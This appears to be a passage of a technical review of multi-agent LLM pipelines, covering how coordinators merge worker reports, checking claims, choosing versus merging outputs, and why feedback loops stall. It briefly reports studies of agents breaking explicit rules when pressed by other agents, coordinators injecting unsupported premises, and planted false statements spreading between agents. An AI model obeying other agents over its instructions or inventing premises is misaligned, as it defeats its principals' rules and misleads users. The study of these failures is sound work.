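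An invented claim can also mislead later work. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. These chains of errors seem uncommon, since only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relied on an earlier hallucination. A coordinator could start one by drawing a false conclusion from the first reports and putting it in the next briefs, where workers would have little reason to question it. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premise injection" for a similar fault, in which the coordinator presents a claim that determines the answer as an established fact, although it is not in the task.

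### Faithful copies of a false report

If worker C misreads the register and reports a valid certificate, and the coordinator repeats this, the answer is wrong but contains no synthesis hallucination. Telling the coordinator to stick closely to the reports is sensible advice against invention, but it would not prevent this error, because the coordinator would have to doubt the report to catch it.

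In a test by Anthropic, a listener model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scripted scouts. The scouts described overlapping parts of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the listeners with a rule that trusts every scout and a rule that excludes the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models recovered more of the gap between these two baselines.

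The listener could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped and because it dealt with the same scouts repeatedly. A coordinator often has neither advantage. Good briefs keep workers from repeating each other's searches, which saves tokens but also removes the contradictions that would expose a mistake. If only worker C looks at safety records, no other report can contradict its findings. It is probably worth having two workers look up the few facts that could decide the answer.

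However, two workers on the same model are not fully independent. Anthropic found that such agents often make the same choices, including bad ones. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of a software project. A second worker gives better protection if it uses a different source, and perhaps a different model.

To measure how false reports spread, Mazumder and colleagues put a false statement in one agent's context in 226 of their tasks, and a judging model marked each later response that treated it as true. The average rate ranged from 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama. Responses counted even if they relied on the statement without stating it. For example, an agent that asks whether the traffic on port 8080 runs in both directions has accepted that 8080 is the right port. In a separate test with Llama, the rate rose from 40% for the least plausible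 false statements to 81% for the most plausible.

For all four models, false statements spread least in the converging layout, where planted strings had survived least often. With GPT-4.1 mini, the rate was 7.1% there and 18.5% in a linear chain. Merging may tend to drop whatever appears in only one branch, whether true or false, but the evidence for this is weak because the differences between layouts were statistically significant only for Llama. If merging does this, the tendency that lost the 97-day rule also gives some protection against a single bad report.

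General scepticism is therefore a poor remedy. A coordinator that distrusts any report the others don't confirm would do better against the lying scout but worse in the supplier case, where the lone report is the one that matters. Anthropic makes the same point by comparing the scouts with its hidden-profile groups, which gave too little weight to facts that only one member had.

A better approach is to weigh each report by its reliability. Suppose that two workers report a valid certificate and one reports that it has lapsed. The two are each right 70% of the time, while the third consulted the register and is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the odds that the certificate has lapsed are

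(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.3)² = 9 ÷ 5.44 ≈ 1.65

which is a probability of about 62%, although a majority vote would go the other way. If the two workers read the same brochure and made the same mistake from it, they count as one source, and the probability rises to 79%.

These figures are invented, and coordinators don't usually have such figures. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes combining reports through model-written summaries as "lossy and uncalibrated". It found no method that explicitly models how uncertain each worker's claims are. A coordinator can partly make up for this by asking each worker where a claim came from, which would at least let it distinguish the register from the brochure.

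### Checking the answer claim by claim

The most thorough way to find unsupported statements is to trace each one back through the pipeline. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) first splits the final answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, a model selects relevant sentences from the texts that the final step used, which in a master-worker pipeline would be the reports. The model returns only sentence numbers, and a program discards any that don't exist, so the model can't invent evidence. A model then judges whether the evidence fully supports the claim. The process moves back one stage at a time until it reaches the original sources or has found no support several times in a row.

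The workers' reports should be checked together, because a statement in the coordinator's answer may depend on more than one of them. For example, if worker A reports suppliers' prices and worker B reports their delivery times, both reports are needed to support the statement that a supplier is "the cheapest that delivers within a week".

Tracing also helps separate the two kinds of false statement. If the reports don't support a claim, the coordinator probably introduced it, and the remedy is to rewrite that sentence from the reports. If the reports support the claim but the worker's sources don't, the worker more likely introduced it, and rewriting the answer won't help. A false claim that a worker copied accurately from a web page would pass both checks.

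Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles, with people judging which claims the sources supported. When the method stopped after three consecutive failures to find support, it caught 71% of the unsupported claims in the book summaries and 56% in the news answers. Of the claims it flagged, 76% in the summaries and 85% in the answers were unsupported. When it stopped after one failure, it caught 87% and 90% of the unsupported claims, but only 44% and 55% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

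A developer therefore has to choose between missed errors and false alarms. Giving a model the whole book and asking it to judge each claim is simpler, but it was much worse at finding errors. GPT-4.1 mini caught 18% of the unsupported claims this way. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. The tests also used fixed summarising procedures, not workers that choose their own searches.

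A citation pass is a similar but weaker check. Zhan and colleagues found that 7% to 21% of the agents' claims cited a document that didn't support them, even though the agent had retrieved another document that did. Salesforce's agent had one of the lower fabrication rates but by far the highest rate of wrong citations. A citation pass therefore needs to compare each sentence with its source as well as attach one. Anthropic's citation agent isn't allowed to change the text, but it could still help with this if it could return unsupported sentences to the coordinator.

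Exact quotations make the comparison easier. When *HTN-Orchestrate* abandons a failed plan and starts again, it carries over only facts that have a verbatim supporting quotation and a source reference. A text search can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, although someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

None of these checks finds omissions, because they all start from the sentences in the answer.

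### Copying facts instead of rewriting them

The alternative to checking what the coordinator rewrote is to have it rewrite less. For structured values such as prices and dates, a program can copy the workers' data into the answer, as in the travel agent. In the version that bypassed the model, 26 of 339 turns still failed, and in 22 of these the model had chosen the wrong filter settings. The user then saw real flights that didn't match the request. Copying was also far cheaper. Hoang estimates that a correct answer cost about 1.2 cents at any length, while for tables of more than 100 rows a correct rewritten answer cost $2.53. (That second figure rests on a single correct answer, so it is only a rough guide.)

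Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the program that filtered the flights also produced the answers used for scoring. A fault in that program could therefore have lowered the score of the rewritten version alone. But performance fell too far as the tables got longer for a small scoring fault to explain, and Hoang checked all 99 failed answers mentioned above by hand.

In the supplier case, a program could build a table of every supplier's price, delivery time and certificate expiry date. The lapsed date would then appear in the answer even if the coordinator didn't mention it. This works only if certificate expiry is one of the fields. The program would also copy any false values, and the coordinator could still write a recommendation that ignores the table.

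Rules and warnings are harder to put in a table. Mazumder and colleagues propose "explicit constraint echoing" at the point where branches meet, but leave testing it to future work. The coordinator could, for example, list every constraint from every report before writing the answer. That would at least make it look for rules that only one worker mentioned. But GPT-4.1 mini dropped the container rule even though the rule had a prominent label, so a coordinator might also drop it from the list. A safer design would have workers return constraints in a separate field and a program copy that field into the answer.

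An answer can also repeat a rule and then break it. In a separate part of the benchmark, where other agents pressed an agent to ignore an explicit rule in its instructions, Qwen broke the rule in 0.9% of turns and Llama in 10.1%. Echoing would also protect a worker's mistaken rule as much as a real one. Echoing is a promising way to prevent omissions, but it needs a test that measures whether the final recommendation changes, not just whether the answer repeats the rule.

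Training the coordinator is another option, and the results so far are encouraging. Li and colleagues ran the coordinator and workers on the same base model, Qwen3.5-27B, and trained only the coordinator. On 90 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the untrained model solved 84 on its own but only 65 when delegating. After training, the pipeline solved all 90. The workers hadn't changed, so they were already capable enough, and the earlier losses came from how the coordinator used them.

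In the last stage of training, Li and colleagues removed examples where the coordinator introduced premises, steered a reviewer towards an expected answer, or failed to pass on information a later agent needed. Accuracy over 688 questions in mathematics, science and research rose from 85.5% to 88.1%, although some of that gain could have come from the extra training itself. The training examples covered only the coordinator's first plan, not its final answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better synthesis.

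## When is it better to choose one output than to merge them?

Merging can drop a fact that only one report contains, so a coordinator might do better to pick the best report and leave it unedited. It can only do this when several workers have attempted the same task. In the supplier case, worker A has only prices and worker C has only safety records, so the coordinator has to merge their reports. If each worker had compared all the suppliers and written its own recommendation, the coordinator could choose one.

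Developers often run the same task several times because a model's attempts vary widely. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, eight times on each of 150 BrowseComp questions. A single run was right 27% of the time, but at least one of the eight runs was right for 59% of the questions. An aggregator is a model that turns several attempts into one answer, either by choosing one or by merging them.

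### How good does the selector have to be?

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, worked out when choosing from a mixed team of models beats using the best single model. Suppose each model on the team writes one answer. Let M be the average quality of these answers, and O the expected quality of the best one. A selector that picks at random gets M on average, and a selector that always picks the best gets O. A selector's skill, s, is the fraction of that distance it covers:

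s = (Q − M) ÷ (O − M)

Here Q is the expected quality of the answer it picks. Rearranging gives

Q = sO + (1 − s)M

Now let B be the expected quality of the best single model's answers. The team does better when M + s(O − M) is greater than B. Subtracting M from both sides and dividing by O − M gives the skill at which the two are equal:

s* = (B − M) ÷ (O − M)

If M is 0.6, O is 0.8 and B is 0.7, then s* is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. With a selector skill of 0.3, the team would score 0.66, which is worse than the 0.7 its best member gets alone. With a skill of 0.8, it would score 0.76. If B were higher than O, no selector could bring the team up to its best member's score.

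The equation for Q follows from the definition of s, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can only measure s, which may change with the task and the team.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that copies of one model give nearly identical answers, so that choosing among them gains nothing. This assumption held in their experiment but clearly failed in Lee and colleagues' runs. When all the attempts come from the best model, B equals M, so the threshold is zero and any selector that beats chance improves on a single run.

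A more doubtful assumption is that merging, like choosing an attempt at random, produces an answer of about average quality. A merged answer is a new text, so it could be worse than the average attempt or better than all of them.

### An experiment in which choosing won

Maryanskyy and colleagues had Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 42 tasks in seven categories, including coding, ethics and summarising. In one condition, three other models compared the answers in pairs and chose one. In another, Claude Sonnet read all three answers and blended them into one. The three judging models then compared each result with an answer from Claude Opus working alone, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than Opus.

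| How the team produced its answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges chose from three different models | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Judges chose from three Claude Opus answers | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| The three different models voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet blended the three answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

With the original judges, choosing beat blending on all 42 tasks, but these judges had also picked the chosen answers, which gave those answers an advantage. With two independent judges, the gap between choosing and blending shrank by 53%, from 0.631 to 0.299. The paper reports that win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, but those figures match the declines in the gaps between conditions. The win rate for choosing fell by about a quarter. The independent judges also called at least half of their comparisons ties, and the researchers dropped a third judge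 that had called nearly every comparison a tie.

The experiment put blending at a disadvantage in other ways. Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, had only one round. It also wrote every blended answer, while the chosen answers kept the original wording of Opus, GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so some of the gap may reflect Sonnet's weaker writing.

The comparison with Opus could also overstate the benefit of choosing. If GPT-5.4 was better than Opus at these tasks, some of the gain may have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from choosing between outputs. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a stricter test that compares the merged answer with every contributing model's answer, including the best one's.

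Replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate for choosing to 0.929, or 0.726 with the independent judges. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot, which would raise s. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the swap also changed which companies' models were on the team, so the result is poor evidence for adding weak models. Weak models may be a bigger risk when merging than when choosing, because a selector can ignore a bad answer completely. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that more varied teams produced better merged answers when member quality stayed the same, but adding variety often meant adding worse models.

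### Short answers and long ones

Lee and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on long answers. They ran three open-weight models eight times per question on six tests. BrowseComp and HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions, mostly have short answers that are right or wrong. Healthbench-Hard contains difficult medical questions and ResearchRubrics contains requests for research reports, and a language model scores these longer answers against a list of criteria. The table gives the scores for MiniMax-M2.5, which had the highest average of the three models. The last column shows the score a perfect selector would get.

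| Test | One run | Choose the most confident answer | Merge the final answers | Merge with access to the traces | Best of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 50.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| HLE | 45.7 | 58.1 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Healthbench-Hard | 9.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 24.5 | 39.0 |
| ResearchRubrics | 40.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 49.7 |

For the method that picks the most confident answer, these scores give an s of about 0.89 on BrowseComp, a little under 0.5 on HLE, and slightly below zero on the two tests with long answers. The model's stated confidence was a good guide to whether a BrowseComp answer was right, but had essentially no relation to the quality of a long answer.

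A better selector would narrow the gap, so Lee and colleagues also tested one. They gave the aggregator the same access to the traces but required it to return one attempt's answer unchanged. This was competitive with merging in some settings but far behind on the long research answers. Their explanation is that a search usually either succeeds or fails, while the good material for a report is spread across attempts. One medical answer might have the best treatment advice and another the only warning about a drug interaction, so choosing one would omit useful information from the other.

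Scoring against a list of criteria probably favours merging, because a merged answer can cover more points. Maryanskyy and colleagues' judges compared whole answers, so a blend could lose for being less coherent. But scoring can't explain the whole disagreement, because merging won in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025), where a judge also compared whole answers. Their model, Command A, wrote five answers to each prompt and then merged them in a single round. In 9 of 11 languages, the merged answers had a higher win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro than answers chosen by a reward model, a model trained to score quality. In translation, the merged versions scored higher in 3 of 10 languages than the best of the five candidates, which is the most that any selector could achieve.

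Merging can help with programs too. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model combined four candidate machine-learning programs into a new one. The merged programs reached an average percentile of 20.6. Choosing one candidate through pairwise comparisons reached 15.4, and choosing by a predicted metric reached 17.3, although the difference between 17.3 and 20.6 could be due to chance.

The case for merging is weaker when a problem has one checkable answer. Khairi and colleagues found that merging had limits on tightly constrained mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that choosing can work as well as merging, and cites earlier work in which merged outputs often copied one of the inputs. It is also easier to train a model to choose, because researchers can check every candidate in advance, while each merged answer is new and needs its own check.

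Even here, merging has one advantage over selecting, which is that it can produce a right answer when every attempt is wrong. One attempt may contain a correct intermediate step and another a valid check, and an aggregator can combine them. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that merged answers differed from the majority on 5% to 15% of questions and were sometimes right when all the attempts were wrong. Lee and colleagues also saw this when MiniMax merged GLM's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. The merged answers were right on 72.7% of questions, although at least one run was right on only 72.0%. The difference is one question out of 150, which is too few to show that such rescues are common.

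### How much the aggregator can read

Eight full traces are usually too long for one context window. Lee and colleagues' system, AggAgent, therefore keeps them out of the aggregator's context and gives it tools to read them. The aggregator starts with the question and some statistics about each trace. It reads the eight final answers, notes where they disagree, searches individual traces by keyword, and opens the steps that look relevant. Then it writes a new answer. Aggregation added an average of 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

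Summarising every trace before merging added 41% and could make the answer worse. On Healthbench-Hard with GLM, a single run scored 8.7, choosing the most confident answer scored 9.9, and merging summaries scored 7.4. Merging the final answers scored 15.7, and AggAgent scored 28.0. Summaries did slightly better than final answers on BrowseComp, where the aggregator mainly needs evidence for a short answer, but they lost too much detail for long answers.

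With MiniMax, most of the gain on Healthbench-Hard came from merging the final answers, and access to the traces added less than three points. Traces also don't help if the aggregator misreads them. The researchers examined 19 HLE questions that at least one MiniMax run answered correctly but AggAgent did not. In 13 of them, the aggregator found the right evidence but misinterpreted or ignored it. It failed to find the evidence in only two.

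In *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the aggregator access to workers' internal states. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to produce later tokens. An aggregator normally receives a worker's text and computes these numbers again. In this system, it receives the stored numbers for each worker's final output instead. These may carry information that the text doesn't, because the worker computed them with its whole context available.

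The system renumbers token positions so that the outputs appear side by side instead of one after another, and it uses a small adapter trained to help the aggregator read them. Training this adapter raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 10% to 63%.

The trained system matched or beat an aggregator reading ordinary text on seven of nine tests and began its answer 2.5 to 11 times sooner. On the 2025 AIME problems it solved 14 of 30, while the text aggregator solved 7. Only one test, diagnosing database faults, gave workers different parts of a task. The trained system solved 36 of 100 cases there, compared with 33 for text. Text was better on GAIA questions that depended on search results. All the agents ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model, so these results don't show that the method would work between different models.

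Liu and colleagues also varied how much of each worker's trace they passed to the aggregator, either as internal states or as text. On 53 GAIA questions, passing only the final output gave 23 correct answers with internal states and 24 with text. Passing the full trace raised both scores to 26. Passing the trace without the tool results gave 18 and 22, which is worse than passing the final output alone. The differences are small, but they suggest that the aggregator benefits from the evidence and not from more of the workers' commentary.

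### Some models merge better than others

In *Attention-MoA*, Wen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had five models answer a prompt, criticise each other's answers and revise them before an aggregator merged the results. Changing only the aggregator raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, from 78.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 91.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both results beat the best single model's 73.5%.

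Wen and colleagues were surprised by Gemini's result because it does well on this test when working alone. Its raw win rate is high, but it ranked fourth of the five models on the length-corrected version, which they used to compare aggregators. An older experiment gives clearer evidence that merging is a separate skill. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the same six models' answers to different aggregators, and scores ranged from 41.5% to 61.3%. WizardLM scored highest of the six when working alone and was the most useful contributor, but it reached only 52.9% as an aggregator.

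Wang and colleagues also found that one model, Qwen1.5-110B, did better when it merged the six answers than when it chose one. Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesize that their own result differs because Wang's system merges over several rounds. But other evidence makes it doubtful that several rounds are necessary. Khairi and colleagues needed only one, and Wen and colleagues' system had already reached 89.5% after its first round, although that round included the criticism and revision.

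The aggregator's strength relative to the workers may matter more. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the best aggregator was a Claude Sonnet model, which was also the strongest single model on the length-corrected measure. Another Sonnet did badly in Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment, where it had to rewrite answers from Opus and GPT-5.4. But in Wang's experiment, Qwen1.5-110B was weaker than WizardLM, and its merged answers still beat WizardLM's own. No experiment here both varied relative strength directly and compared merging with choosing.

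A stronger aggregator also seems to help most when it has less to read. When Lee and colleagues replaced GLM with MiniMax as the aggregator of GLM's runs, the average score rose by 2.4 points when the aggregator was given final answers and 4.1 points when it was given summaries, but only 0.7 points when it had access to the traces. A developer who can't afford a stronger aggregator might therefore get much of the benefit by giving the existing one access to the traces.

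Suppose three workers each compare all the suppliers. Two recommend the cheapest, and the third recommends another because it found the lapsed certificate. A vote would pick the wrong supplier. A judge that saw only the recommendations would have to guess whether the certificate had lapsed, while an aggregator with access to the traces could find the register entry in the third worker's search. The company can pick only one supplier, so there is little point in merging the recommendations. The coordinator should probably choose one recommendation but merge the workers' evidence on prices, delivery times and safety records, because each worker may have found something useful that the others missed.

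## Why does poor feedback produce loops instead of better work?

In a feedback round, the coordinator often checks the workers' reports, and it must revise its final answer if a separate checker rejects it.

A feedback round can fail at four points. The checker can reach the wrong verdict, or it can reach the right one but write a comment that doesn't say what to change. The worker can fail to act on a clear comment. The brief itself may contain the fault, so every new attempt repeats it.

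The supplier case could go wrong in any of these ways. A checker that only verifies prices would accept the recommendation. The earlier request for "stronger support" combines the right verdict with an unhelpful comment. Even if the checker states plainly that the certificate has lapsed, the coordinator might add a sentence about it and still recommend the same supplier. If the coordinator was told to pick the lowest price, it would choose the same supplier again.

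### How often does a loop end with the right answer?

Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, independently of earlier rounds. The checker accepts a right attempt with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and the loop stops at the first acceptance. The probability of stopping in any given round is

s = pa + (1 − p)b

so the loop takes 1 ÷ s rounds on average. The accepted answer is right with probability

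pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a system that generates many candidates and submits a random one from those the checker accepts. The table shows the case where only one attempt in ten is right (p = 0.1).

| Checker | a | b | Average rounds | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 25% |
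| Strict | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 53% |

The strict checker rejects half of the right attempts, but the answers it accepts are right twice as often as the lenient checker's, because it is 10 times as likely to accept a right attempt as a wrong one. The lenient checker is only 3 times as likely. Running the loop longer raises the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right, because the formula for accuracy doesn't include the number of rounds.

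Developers usually limit the number of rounds, which makes the choice of checker less obvious. With a limit of three rounds, the lenient checker accepts a right answer in 18% of runs and a wrong one in 55%. The strict checker accepts a right answer in 14%, a wrong one in 12%, and nothing in the other 74%. If having no answer counts as zero, the strict checker is better when a wrong answer does more than about a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good.

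Useful feedback raises p between rounds. If the first comment raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, 45% of accepted answers are right even with the lenient checker, and acceptance takes 2.3 rounds on average. If the comments don't change p, the loop only draws similar attempts until the checker accepts one. If the brief makes a right answer impossible, p is zero and every accepted answer is wrong. The lenient checker then accepts a wrong answer after 3.3 rounds on average, and the strict checker after 20.

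Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so a loop can be stuck on one task while working well on most others. In Iyengar's example, Llama 3 8B, a small model, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The tasks still in the loop after many rounds are mostly hard ones, and there is more reason to doubt an accepted result on a hard task.

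Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a standard set of tests, then used a much larger set to find wrong programs that had passed. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. With weak models and a high penalty, the best number could be zero. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the standard tests, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

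Adding more checkers doesn't reliably solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics test were accepted by at least six of eight judging models. A majority vote lowers the accuracy of accepted answers when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. For example, if a vote raises the acceptance rate from 0.90 to 0.95 for right answers and from 0.30 to 0.36 for wrong ones, it accepts more right answers, but a larger share of what it accepts is wrong. Iyengar found that real judges had this problem on the mathematics test but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

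### Can a model check its own work?

The simplest checker is the model that wrote the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

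Earlier experiments had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The answer key is a perfect checker (a = 1 and b = 0), but someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model to produce them.

Huang and colleagues also found that feedback can look useful because it makes up for a poor prompt. In an earlier experiment on writing under constraints, self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the score was 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it.

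*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that models could improve an answer when they had reliable feedback but had trouble producing such feedback themselves. It recommended self-correction mainly for tasks where an external tool can check the result, such as programming.

Newer evidence is more favourable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning, and a range of open-weight models often corrected them before finishing the answer. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a separate self-critique step improved results in most settings, and the revisions made few right answers wrong. The gains were modest, though. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, improved from 55.6% to 58.0% on one mathematics test and solved two of the 30 problems in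 the 2025 AIME, up from none.

The 2023 title is too sweeping today, but one of the limits behind it remains. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that internal feedback can't supply missing knowledge. For example, a coordinator that reviews its own recommendation can notice that it ignored worker C's report, but not that a certificate has lapsed if no worker looked it up.

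### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

A different model may catch errors that the writer misses. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this with three agents in a fixed sequence. A planner answered a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the planner's choice, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak called it a repair when an agent changed a wrong answer to a right one, and a harm when it did the opposite.

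Critics mostly helped, but only slightly. GPT-4o repaired 5.2% of cases and harmed 0.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 3.0% and harmed 1.9%. Claude was more useful as an executor, repairing 10.0% and harming 0.25%. These percentages appear to be shares of all the exam questions in one benchmark, AGIEval, rather than only those the previous agent got wrong, so a low repair rate may just mean that the previous agent made few mistakes.

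Barrak concludes that most unrecovered failures begin with the planner. But on AGIEval, later agents also corrected many of the planner's errors, at least when the planner was weak. GPT-4o was wrong as planner in 213 of 526 cases, while the reported accuracies imply only 84 wrong final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong as planner in 58 of 789 cases, and 57 final answers were wrong. The later agents made almost no net difference in that setup, probably because questions that are too hard for a strong model tend to be too hard for the others too.

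Barrak also reports that, on programming questions, three copies of Claude in sequence scored 61.4% with a simple handoff between agents and 97.6% with a structured one. Most of this gain seems to come from the prompt or answer format, and probably little of it comes from agents correcting each other. In the structured pipelines, Claude as planner was right about 96% of the time before any other agent had seen its answer, but on its own it had scored only 53.5% on the same questions. On logic questions, the structured handoff made no difference to the all-Claude pipeline.

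### When the comment is right and the worker still fails

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to nearly ideal feedback. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution, wrote a comment explaining the error. A filter removed the answer from the comment. The loop ran for up to ten rounds.

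With specific comments, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the good comments. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options.

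Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never got right. In 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and version, the feedback was sound but the model still failed. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed helped, but did not close the gap. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the topic explained the failures. The paper calls them "feedback resistance", but some of the problems may have been too hard for the models, since a correct hint doesn't guarantee that a model can finish a competition problem.

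*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided that difficulty by using tasks that require little reasoning. Nineteen models wrote short texts under constraints such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, with the number of words to add or cut if the count was wrong. Each model could revise up to eight times.

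Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so the strongest models now handle precise, mechanical feedback almost perfectly. Among the other models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% for Qwen3 32B. Better first drafts don't fully explain the gaps. When Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'. One of the Qwen models typically left the word count unchanged whether the program's feedback was to cut 10 words or add 20.

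In 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of constraint, the model produced at least one draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues also found that repetition predicted continued failure in exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions. The odds of eventual success were about one-twentieth as high at the maximum rate of repetition as with no repetition, after adjusting for the current draft's distance from its target.

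To test whether old drafts in the context cause the repetition, the researchers took models that were stuck, deleted the earlier drafts and comments, and kept only the current draft and its list of violations. The chance that the next draft would be new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but their eventual success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. Clearing the context can therefore get a worker out of a loop, but the worker may still fail the task. On some other tasks, clearing the history made models more likely to repeat themselves.

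### What makes a comment useful?

A comment's value also depends on the worker that acts on it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, first replaced a smaller critic with a larger one while keeping the worker the same. A judging model rated the larger critic's comments more highly, but the worker's revisions barely improved on average. They then gave identical comments to smaller and larger workers, and the larger workers followed the comments more closely and improved more. A developer who can afford only one upgrade might therefore get more from a stronger worker than from a stronger critic.

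They also trained a critic for a particular worker. The critic wrote several comments on a draft, and the worker revised the draft once for each comment. A judging model scored each comment on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the worker followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The training favoured comments that scored above the average for that draft. The trained critic, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), led to better revisions than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training.

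When Kim and colleagues trained the worker as well, its score on a writing test rose from 72.33 to 76.72. The tasks were open-ended writing and research, and language models scored them, so the results don't show whether trained critics also make factual answers more accurate.

Feedback can also narrow the work. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), models listed the weaknesses of scientific papers, received comments from a judging model, and wrote a second list. With Llama 3 8B, the comments raised precision by about 8 points but lowered recall, the share of known weaknesses listed, by nearly 13 points. The model refined its existing points and looked for fewer new ones. A stronger model improved after one round, but further rounds helped less and sometimes made the list worse.

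This makes omissions hard to fix through feedback, because most comments, like the claim-by-claim checks described earlier, start from what is already in the text. To detect an omission such as the certificate, the checker needs worker C's report or a list of points any recommendation must cover.

### Faults that a retry repeats

Sometimes no comment to the worker can help because the error is in what the worker received. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of calculations, where each stage used the previous stage's result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the chain, either as plain arithmetic or with the same numbers presented as a loan application. The table shows how often the final result was right over 30 runs per entry.

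| Planted fault | Plain arithmetic | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

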